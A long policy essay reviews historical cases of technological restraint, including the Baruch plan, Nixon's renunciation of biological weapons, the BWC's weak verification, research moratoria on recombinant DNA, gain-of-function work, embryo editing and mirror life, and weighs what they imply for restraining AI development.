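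Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. His version added penalties that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first. It never accepted the plan, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed scholars' explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blamed the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. This suspicion is easy to understand, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own work and admit inspectors while only the United States had bombs, and then trust the Americans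 to disarm.

The plan was broad because it covered every country, but fairly fine-grained about technology because it would have allowed peaceful work to continue. Its failure shows that even a narrow limit can fail if it leaves one rival ahead. Boudreaux and colleagues thought the later Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further.

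Zaidi and Dafoe also drew a more hopeful lesson from the years 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the bomb led people to take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt in person, and influential Americans genuinely considered giving up their nuclear monopoly.

### Countries that gave up the bomb

Individual countries have given up nuclear weapons far more often than the great powers have. In a Verfassungsblog essay, Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says that states abandoned most of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so if each accounts for one programme, the other 22 to 29 left no arsenal. But the total includes countries that only considered a bomb as well as South Africa, which built six and dismantled them around 1990.

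Fear of the technology itself was seldom the main reason countries ended their nuclear weapons programmes. Sweden gave up in the 1960s, after years of research, because a bomb would have taken money from its other forces, opposition had grown at home, and its leaders expected American help in a war. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry after civilian governments replaced military ones, and agreed to inspect each other's facilities. South Africa gave up its weapons because it faced fewer threats as the Cold War ended and wanted to escape its isolation. War and inspections ended Iraq's programme, and Libya traded its programme for better relations with the West.

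These abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are still the best evidence that a decisive military technology doesn't have to spread to every country that could build it. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and the number has never come close to that. But some of the countries that stopped, such as South Korea, could still rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. Most of these decisions were also closer to non-proliferation than to relinquishment, because other countries kept the technology.

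### How much the record proves

Maas argued that the historical record makes restraint look rarer than it is. People remember weapons that were built and treaties that failed, while unbuilt proposals end up as obscure footnotes. People who do notice such a proposal may assume it could never have worked.

This effect could be large. Suppose that people consider 200 attractive but dangerous technologies, build 160 and give up the other 40 because of the danger. If historians find records of all 160 but only 10 of the 40, they will think that people gave up about 6% of such technologies, when the true figure is 20%.

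Maas and AI Impacts searched for cases of restraint, so the length of their lists doesn't show how often restraint happens. A fairer test, which neither collection attempts, would start with technologies that informed people once considered both valuable and dangerous, then track what happened to each.

Many of the technologies may also have been poor ones. Maas wrote that electric cars once had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars, but lost it because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. One reader of the essay found this very implausible and blamed the batteries, whose energy density rose about fivefold just between 1990 and 2020. Another replied that the two explanations overlap, since people considered electric cars feminine partly because the cars made shorter trips and didn't need cranking by hand. That may well be true, but giving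 up a car with a short range is weak evidence that people can resist a valuable technology.

Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb has the same problem. The bomb would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but a country with ordinary hydrogen bombs had little use for it. Biological weapons are a more promising test, because the United States had a working arsenal when it renounced them.

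Grace used the point about poor technologies to argue for optimism. She imagined a machine that sprays excrement in its user's eyes, which probably nobody has built because nobody wants one. If a superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, it is at least as useless, and people have no underlying economic incentive to build it. On this view, stopping it depends more on judging the danger accurately than on self-sacrifice. Grace allowed that developers might misjudge the danger, or might care more about scientific success than about later harms. These exceptions cover much of the dispute, because developers disagree about how great the danger is.

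### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Maas thought countries had found it easier to drop a technology on their own when development was long and uncertain and produced nothing profitable along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked the technology. A nuclear-powered aircraft fits this description because one government can cancel it and it earns nothing until it flies. Maas found these features weaker or absent in AI. Companies can sell each model while they develop the next, and if one company stops, the others can continue. He also thought AI lacked many of the features that had made joint bans on weapons possible. He therefore recommended restraint only as a backup strategy, and accepted that its prospects might remain poor.

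Korzekwa added that climate scientists could keep geoengineering taboo while few people worked on it, but many researchers have already built careers in AI. He also expected companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of geoengineering or nuclear power. The most important difference is how the risk grows. For someone worried about nuclear waste, two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so building half as many removes about half the danger. But if a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, restraint as strong as nuclear power has faced would still be inadequate. Korzekwa nevertheless expected social norms to help, especially if people came to see building AI in defiance of the rules the way they now see building an unauthorised reactor.

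Governments may also have less time to decide whether to restrain AI than South Africa had with nuclear weapons, which it could still give up after building them. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they came to agree that they should. AI chips are spreading to more countries, researchers are publishing efficient ways to train models on scattered computers, and companies are racing to automate AI research. Nobody knows how far these trends can go before restraint becomes impossible or extremely costly, so governments might discover the limit only after passing it.

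## Did giving up biological weapons work?

The United States had a working biological arsenal in 1969 and gave it up without asking any other country to do the same. Joy took this as a reason to hope that people could forgo other dangerous technologies. Hughes pointed out that the Soviet Union and several other countries secretly expanded their programmes after signing a treaty against them. Both accounts are broadly accurate. The United States lost little by its decision, which helped to make biological weapons disreputable almost everywhere but did not stop the Soviet Union from building the largest biological weapons programme in history.

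### Why Nixon ended the American programme

The American programme was large and mature. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a testing site in Utah, and a factory in Arkansas that loaded agents into bombs and spray tanks. The programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of a book about it.

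President Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in the spring of 1969. The government also faced pressure from abroad. The American ambassador to the United Nations warned in a letter that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the government did not settle its position, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the declassified papers.

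That October, National Security Council staff summarised the case for and against biological weapons. The agents were cheap, and a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could predict or confine the effects. Because an attack would take time to detect and a counterattack time to work, retaliating in kind would probably achieve nothing. In an all-out nuclear war, germs would be redundant. Agents that only incapacitate people seemed useful mainly for striking first at an unprepared enemy that could not escalate. The stocks also decayed, so the army had to keep replacing them, at a cost of $800,000 a year for sixteen tons of wheat rust, a crop disease.

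Officials considered four options, ranging from a full arsenal to purely defensive research. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported purely defensive research, the only option that would let the United States back a British proposal for a treaty against biological weapons.

Nixon chose it on 25 November 1969. The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced lethal and incapacitating biological weapons alike. But Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation, while promising never to use them first. (Hughes writes that Nixon dismantled the chemical programme, which is wrong. The country had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents at the time.)

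The first instruction in the order was to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare", as Laird had urged. This probably mattered because, as long as officials treated both kinds of weapon as one category, giving up biological weapons could seem to mean giving up nerve gas as well. Separating them let Nixon give up biological weapons, which he thought useless, and keep chemical weapons, which he thought might deter an attack.

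Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, instead emphasized to the public the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. The two explanations overlap, since a weapon that nobody can control is both dangerous and of little military use. Both make the decision an easier kind of relinquishment than the one Joy wanted, in which people would give up things they badly want.

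Joy offered a third explanation, that these weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy for rogue nations and terrorists to copy. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who lobbied the administration, made a similar argument, that it was not in a nuclear power's interest to pioneer a cheap weapon of mass destruction that others could imitate. The staff of the National Security Council noted that virtually any industrial nation could make the agents, but based their argument mostly on the agents' lack of military value and the political harm of keeping them.

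The worry about imitation is clearer in the debate over toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Toxins do not reproduce, and chemists might be able to synthesise some of them, so it was unclear whether Nixon's decision covered them. Gerard Smith, the head of the government's arms control agency, recommended renouncing them all, warning that American interest in their military use might stimulate other countries' interest. Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years.

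### A treaty that bans purposes

Before Nixon endorsed the British proposal, only Canada had backed it. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it agreed to deal with biological weapons first. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. More than 185 countries now belong to it.

Article I contains the main rule. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this test a general-purpose criterion because it depends on how somebody intends to use an agent. Members also promise not to have weapons or equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

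The criterion makes the convention fine-grained about microbes, because it does not outlaw any of them as such. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and clinics inject botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest substances known, to smooth wrinkles. But its ban on weapons is broad, covering any microbe used as a weapon, including those that nobody had engineered in 1972. A list of forbidden microbes would have hindered medicine and left new weapons legal until members agreed to add them.

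Hughes concluded from the history of arms control that a complete ban on a technology with beneficial uses has never been politically feasible. The convention suggests a way around this. Governments could agree to ban the weapons completely because they did not have to give up the beneficial uses of biology.

The drawback is that inspectors can see a fermenter but not what it is for. Quantity is sometimes a good clue, since nobody needs tons of anthrax to make a vaccine. At smaller scales it helps much less, because people who design defences also want to know how an attack would work. Nixon's own order allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where planning defences required it. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan for controlling atomic weapons would have avoided this problem by forbidding national uranium plants outright, but countries would have had to give up useful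 plants as well.

### The Soviet programme

In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), Nixon promised that the intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes, and that the United States would not be vulnerable to surprise by a country that cheated. A month earlier, the staff of the National Security Council had written that intelligence about biological weapons was "necessarily very limited", and they turned out to be right.

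The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official keepers. In 1973, the year after it signed, its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make drugs and vaccines but secretly developed weapons. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in *Biohazard* (1999). He estimated that about 60,000 people worked on biological weapons at the programme's peak, in Biopreparat and elsewhere. By his account, one factory in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tons of anthrax agent within a year of an order to mobilise. Such figures are hard to check, but Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas also describe an enormous effort in their 2012 history of the programme, the fullest one written.

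The first strong evidence came from an accident in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, where people began dying of anthrax in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, while the American government suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Meselson, who had pressed for the American renunciation ten years earlier, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city to interview the victims' families and map where the victims had been.

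The team published its results in *Science* in 1994. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and animals had died in villages further along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind on one day, 2 April. At least 66 people had died, and the team calculated that less than a gram of spores might have been enough to cause the outbreak.

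Even after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, Western governments did not begin to understand how big the Soviet programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991 and saw chambers built for explosive tests, which vaccine research does not require. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open sites to one another, but the visits stopped within a few years and Russia never let outsiders into its military laboratories. Since 2021 the American government has said in its annual compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

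A defector revealed the programme's scale only about 17 years after the treaty was signed. This is a very poor record, given how likely detection must be to deter cheating in the simple game between two states.

The Soviet Union may have cheated partly because its officials thought the Americans were cheating too. Alibek wrote that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence strengthened this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret programme after the United States had given up its weapons.

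National Security Council staff had foreseen part of this problem, writing that the policy's credibility would depend on decisions about the Arkansas factory, the existing stocks and the "openness" of Fort Detrick. Nixon handed over the factory and part of Fort Detrick to medical research. Suspicion may also have been a convenient excuse for Soviet leaders, who could have asked for mutual inspections if they had wanted to know.

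### Why the treaty has no inspectors

The first British draft would have let the United Nations Secretary-General investigate complaints. The final treaty sends complaints to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union also resisted intrusive inspections. The United States accepted a treaty without them, partly because it thought biological weapons had so little military value that undetected cheating would not matter much.

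Members later tried to fix this. From 1986 they agreed to exchange information about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, though many never sent any. In 1995, after revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, they began negotiating a verification protocol. The draft would have required countries to declare their most relevant facilities, allowed visits to them, and created an organisation to investigate suspected violations.

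The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiators said that the inspections would not catch cheats but would put defence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. At a conference that December, American officials also proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. The United States remained a member of the convention, so it is still bound never to make biological weapons. Hughes is mistaken in writing that it withdrew, but he is right that the talks had other problems, including demands from developing countries for help in acquiring biotechnology.

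The American objection was partly sound. A plant that makes vaccines can switch to making weapons, and its staff can clean the equipment before visitors arrive. But inspectors can still recognise weapons work, as visitors to Soviet sites did in 1991. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors noticed that the government could not account for many tons of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons. Those inspectors had far greater powers than the protocol would have granted, because Iraq had just lost a war. The protocol would probably have made cheating more awkward, but detection still would not have been very likely.

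Events later in 2001 showed how hard it could be to tell defensive work from offensive work. That September the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. Officials called the work defensive, and they may well have been right, but they would have been alarmed to find another country doing the same. Weeks later, letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans. The FBI eventually blamed a vaccine scientist at Fort Detrick, although a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

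Members have not revived the protocol. In 2022 they set up a working group to consider ways to strengthen the convention, including verification, and gave it until the end of 2025. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would work.

The convention still had no inspectors in late 2026, and experts were still discussing what to add to it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative called the pace of biological innovation a "defining test" for the treaty in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Writing for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Lopez Conte (2026) reported on discussions about scientific advice and practical tools in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological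 Weapons Convention*. Khotcholava (2026), also writing for UNIDIR, argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must also cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and equipment.

### What inspectors achieved with chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a similar general-purpose criterion, but it also has an inspectorate. Members must declare their stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The inspectors also routinely visit chemical plants, concentrating on substances in three published lists.

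| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| What it forbids | Microbes and toxins without a peaceful justification, and weapons that use them | Toxic chemicals for purposes the treaty does not permit, and weapons that use them |
| Permanent staff | A handful | About 500 |
| Routine inspections | None | Military sites and chemical plants |
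| If one member suspects another | It can consult the other or complain to the Security Council | It can also demand a surprise inspection, though no member ever has |
| Some known or alleged violators | Soviet Union, South Africa | Syria, Russia |

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, completing the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. This is one of the largest acts of disarmament ever, although it finished 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. It was easier to verify than biological disarmament would be. The staff of the National Security Council pointed out in 1969 that armies need chemical agents in large quantities. A useful chemical arsenal therefore fills warehouses, whereas a country that wants biological weapons can keep a few vials and grow more later.

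The inspectors could not guarantee that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared everything, or that they would comply afterwards. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine, and had killed 43 people with chlorine in Douma in 2018. Nobody can abolish chlorine, because people need it to clean drinking water.

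Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet chemists. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Members did not add Novichoks to the lists that guide inspections until 2019, but the general-purpose criterion had always made them illegal as weapons.

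### What the precedent is worth

Nixon's decision is good evidence that a country can safely give up a weapon on its own if it doesn't need the weapon. The United States did not depend on Soviet compliance, because its nuclear arsenal could deter an attack whether or not the Soviet Union had biological weapons, so the Soviet violation did it little harm. A state that expected a technology to be decisive would be in a very different position, and Nixon himself kept the country's nuclear weapons and nerve gas.

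The decision also made a wider agreement possible. The United States could hardly have backed the British draft while keeping a biological arsenal, and the treaty would have meant little without American support. This counts in Joy's favour, because giving up a weapon first can lead to a joint limit as well as substitute for one.

The effect of the resulting norm is harder to judge. No government today openly claims a right to biological weapons, and violators have gone to great expense to hide their programs. But in the late 1980s American officials believed that about ten countries were developing them. Most of the others may have abstained because, like Nixon, they saw little use for the weapons. Chemical weapons also suggest that usefulness matters. Verification is much stronger for them, yet governments have used them more often than biological weapons in recent decades, probably because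 a small chemical attack is easier to control and more useful on a battlefield.

Hughes is therefore right that a treaty without inspections could not restrain a determined great power. That doesn't mean the treaty was worthless or that the United States should have kept its weapons. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and an American arsenal would have given it another reason to continue.

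The precedent is least reassuring for the technologies Joy feared most, because a single violator might cause a catastrophe with them. Anthrax seldom spreads between people, so the outbreak caused by the leak at Sverdlovsk ended after killing dozens. By Alibek's account, the same programme also produced tons of smallpox, which does spread between people.

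## What happened when scientists halted their own experiments?

Biologists have several times stopped legal and often well-funded experiments because they feared what the work might produce. They did so with early genetic engineering, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, the editing of embryos that would grow into children, and most recently mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Mirror life is the closest modern match to Joy's proposal, because it was not yet possible to create when researchers asked that nobody do so.

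### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s scientists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

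The letter also called for a meeting to decide what should happen next. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to end the halt for most experiments after about seven months. Experiments with a higher estimated hazard would require stricter precautions, ranging from ordinary laboratory care to sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

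The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research in the United States, turned these conclusions into guidelines for its grantees in June 1976. According to ORF Middle East, the meeting also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

No violation of the 1974 halt ever came to light, but a team in San Francisco broke the guidelines in 1977. It used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified while racing to copy the rat gene for insulin. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with certified carrier DNA. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own halt on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It lifted the halt the next year after a panel of residents recommended some extra safeguards.

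NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. The feared epidemics had not appeared, and tests suggested that the weakened bacteria did poorly outside the laboratory. The fear was probably exaggerated, but nobody could have known that in 1974, and finding out delayed only a small part of one field by a few months.

Critics have mostly objected to who made the decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the moratorium and lifted it. Historians such as Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright argued that the organisers had framed the issue as one of laboratory safety, which scientists were best placed to settle. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The rules that came out of the meeting protected only against accidents, although a discussion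 of weapons would hardly have stopped the Soviets, who wanted these techniques for their secret weapons programme.

### Making pathogens more dangerous

The next big dispute concerned bird flu. The H5N1 strain had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research, because it gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability. Defenders say it shows which natural strains to watch and prepare vaccines for, while opponents say it creates the pandemic virus it is supposed to guard against.

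In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. Sixty days proved too short, and the pause lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers ended it for countries that had decided on the conditions for such work. They had never said they might give up the experiments, and the pause achieved their stated purpose, which was to explain the benefits of the work and let governments review their policies.

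The US government imposed the second halt. In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped funding new research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and asked scientists already doing such work to pause. About 20 projects stopped at first, though NIH later let roughly half of them resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a new system for reviewing such projects before funding them. Under that system, officials allowed both original bird flu laboratories to restart.

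Whether anybody broke the 2014 pause depends on how one defines the research it covered. The pause applied to research expected to produce a dangerous result, so it depended heavily on what the people who wanted to do the research expected. In 2016 NIH officials asked EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whether the pause covered its planned experiments on bat coronaviruses. They concluded that it did not, provided that EcoHealth stopped and reported if any altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which infected mice became sicker, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said that these viruses were too different from the covid virus to have caused the pandemic.

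President Trump started the third halt in May 2025 with an executive order suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. He signed it the day before a stricter review policy, written under President Biden, was due to take effect. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the two notices the agency issued in May and June 2025 to carry out the order. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they took more than 14 months.

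The United States Government (2026) issued that replacement on 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, making it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The ban doesn't list specific pathogens, so it covers new ones automatically. Scientists must classify their own proposals, and an independent board then reviews any that might fall under the ban. If an approved project unexpectedly produces a banned result, the scientists must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

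Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to tell institutions how to comply and until mid-January 2027 to write the rules into their grants. The 2025 suspension stays in force until they do.

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research. The prohibition applies only to public money, and the United States Government concedes in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a new law. Universities that accept federal money must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but a company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. Work done purely on computers is exempt unless it involves a foreign organisation on a government list.

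CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the banned categories are broad enough to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. This is Hughes's objection about lost defences, applied to a real ban. The society's chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer laboratories. The policy exempts the development of essential medicines and vaccines, but it's unclear whether that exemption would apply to an experiment that might reveal which mutations a vaccine needs to cover. The seven outcomes are also much easier to recognise after an experiment than before it, since scientists often do an experiment because they don't know how it will turn out.

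### Edited children

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child and its descendants carry the change. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that using genome editing to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until the safety problems were resolved and there was broad social consensus. They did not oppose embryo research that stopped short of pregnancy.

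In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited human embryos anyway and that twin girls had been born from them. He had altered a gene called CCR5, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. A third child was born in 2019. Other scientists condemned the work almost unanimously. The editing was imprecise, simpler methods could have prevented any special danger of infection the children faced, and he had not properly informed the parents. A Chinese court jailed him for three years for practising medicine illegally, and implanting an edited embryo has been a specific crime in China since 2021.

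His case bears on Joy's hope that scientists would report violations by their colleagues. Several American researchers had known or suspected what He was planning. Some advised him against it, but none made his plans public. He also claimed to be following the guidance of the American National Academies, which in 2017 had set out conditions under which heritable editing might be acceptable. He did not meet those conditions, but when a rule forbids something "until" people reach a consensus, a determined person can easily interpret it in their own favor.

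In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, proposed a firmer arrangement in *Nature*, under which countries would promise not to allow any gene-edited pregnancies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, spent about two years on international discussion and found broad agreement among its citizens. Governments never adopted the plan. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two partner organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium.

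By then investors had become interested in embryo editing. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study it, and said it would not try to start a pregnancy unless the research showed the method was safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive's backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and that the company had looked at working in the United Arab Emirates. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering a trial of embryo editing, but Congress has to renew the ban with the budget each year.

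The norm against heritable genome editing has had one known violator in more than ten years, which is better than many people expected in 2018. Dozens of countries also prohibit such editing by law or regulation. But for most of that time, editing was unreliable and had few medical uses that embryo testing could not serve. A company that made editing reliable would put much more strain on the norm than He Jiankui did.

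### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed units and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse all of them. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life because all the molecules would have to flip at once, so somebody would have to build it. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) estimates that this is 10 to 30 years away.

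In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave a team several million dollars to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) puts the sum at $4 million, and *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (Asimov Press) puts it at $3 million. Chinese and European agencies supported related projects. In 2024 the biochemist Kate Adamala, one of the American project's four leaders, was the first author of the paper that asked everybody to stop trying to make mirror cells.

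That paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Science* that December with a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors included others who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. They argued that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so the defences of people, animals and plants might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many other predators and most natural antibiotics might not affect it either. It could grow in many environments because enough of its possible nutrients have no handedness. The authors could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

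They also rejected the safeguard of an artificial "vitamin", which nanotechnologists had proposed for replicators. Mutation or human error might defeat it, and once a mirror bacterium with this safeguard existed, another laboratory could remove the safeguard with comparatively little effort. They doubted that a defence would work after release, because nobody could distribute antibiotics or resistant crops across whole ecosystems. They also saw little benefit in creating mirror life, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living cell. If they are right about all this, mirror life is the rare case in which the expected-value argument for a complete ban is easy, because the loss could be enormous and the benefit is close to nothing.

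The scientists may be wrong about some of this. Asimov Press notes that the words "may" and "possible" occur hundreds of times in the technical report. Immune systems also recognise microbes by sugary molecules called glycans, whose handedness varies more between species than that of proteins, so a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger response than mirror proteins do alone. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but Ireland describes the evidence on immunity as less certain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the centre, wants laboratories to check it with experiments that bring nobody closer to a mirror organism. This seems well worth doing, and Joy's critics seldom had such a way to learn about the danger.

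### Where to stop on the way to mirror life

Almost nobody defends creating mirror bacteria, so the argument is about which earlier steps to stop. Adamala and colleagues recommended banning research aimed at creating them. They also recommended that governments prevent the creation of two precursors, a complete set of mirror genes and a set of mirror proteins sufficient for a cell, and suggested monitoring purchases of certain mirror building blocks of DNA. But they wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules made for research or medicine, and thought that most work on ordinary synthetic cells should continue. Their proposal is therefore broad in its treatment of mirror organisms, including ones with safeguards, but fine-grained in its treatment of related research.

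Zhu (2025), a biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, replied in *Nature* that limits on basic research would be premature. His group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 units, the longest reported. Since 2016 it has also been working on a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that makes proteins in cells. A bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of correctly assembled components, and researchers cannot yet assemble even an ordinary living cell from its parts. Dozens of mirror molecules are drug candidates because the body breaks them down slowly and reacts to them mildly. Zhu compared an early halt to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. Sven Klussmann, the founder of a drug company, also warned against restricting research too early, as Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* reported.

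Zhu proposed that governments write rules to prevent harmful mirror organisms when somebody first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts. He reasoned that a mirror version would be much harder to build, so there would still be time. That holds only if mirror parts are still hard to make at that point. If chemists have made them easy to produce by then, as a mirror ribosome is meant to do, governments could have little time to act. The proposal would be more convincing if it also included monitoring progress on mirror parts.

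The two sides disagree most directly about the ribosome. Zhu expects it to speed up drug discovery greatly. Fady would prefer that nobody make one. He could accept its use outside cells if nobody ever went on to put it into a living or synthetic cell, but that would be hard to check.

In *Reconsidering “Mirror Life”*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, John Evans and four colleagues asked for a "clear, practicable line" for precursor research. Two of them, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had signed the original warning. According to slides from a National Academies workshop, people could read a ban on mirror bacteria as allowing everything up to the point where the final step is trivial, or as forbidding anything that might someday help. The UK Government's *Mirror life* reports that experts at a British roundtable in January 2025 distinguished mirror components from anything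 that can replicate itself. That distinction is easy to apply, but people could still read it in the first, permissive way. *Mirror life research trajectories*, by the policy research organisation RAND, found no established mechanism for deciding which research to restrict.

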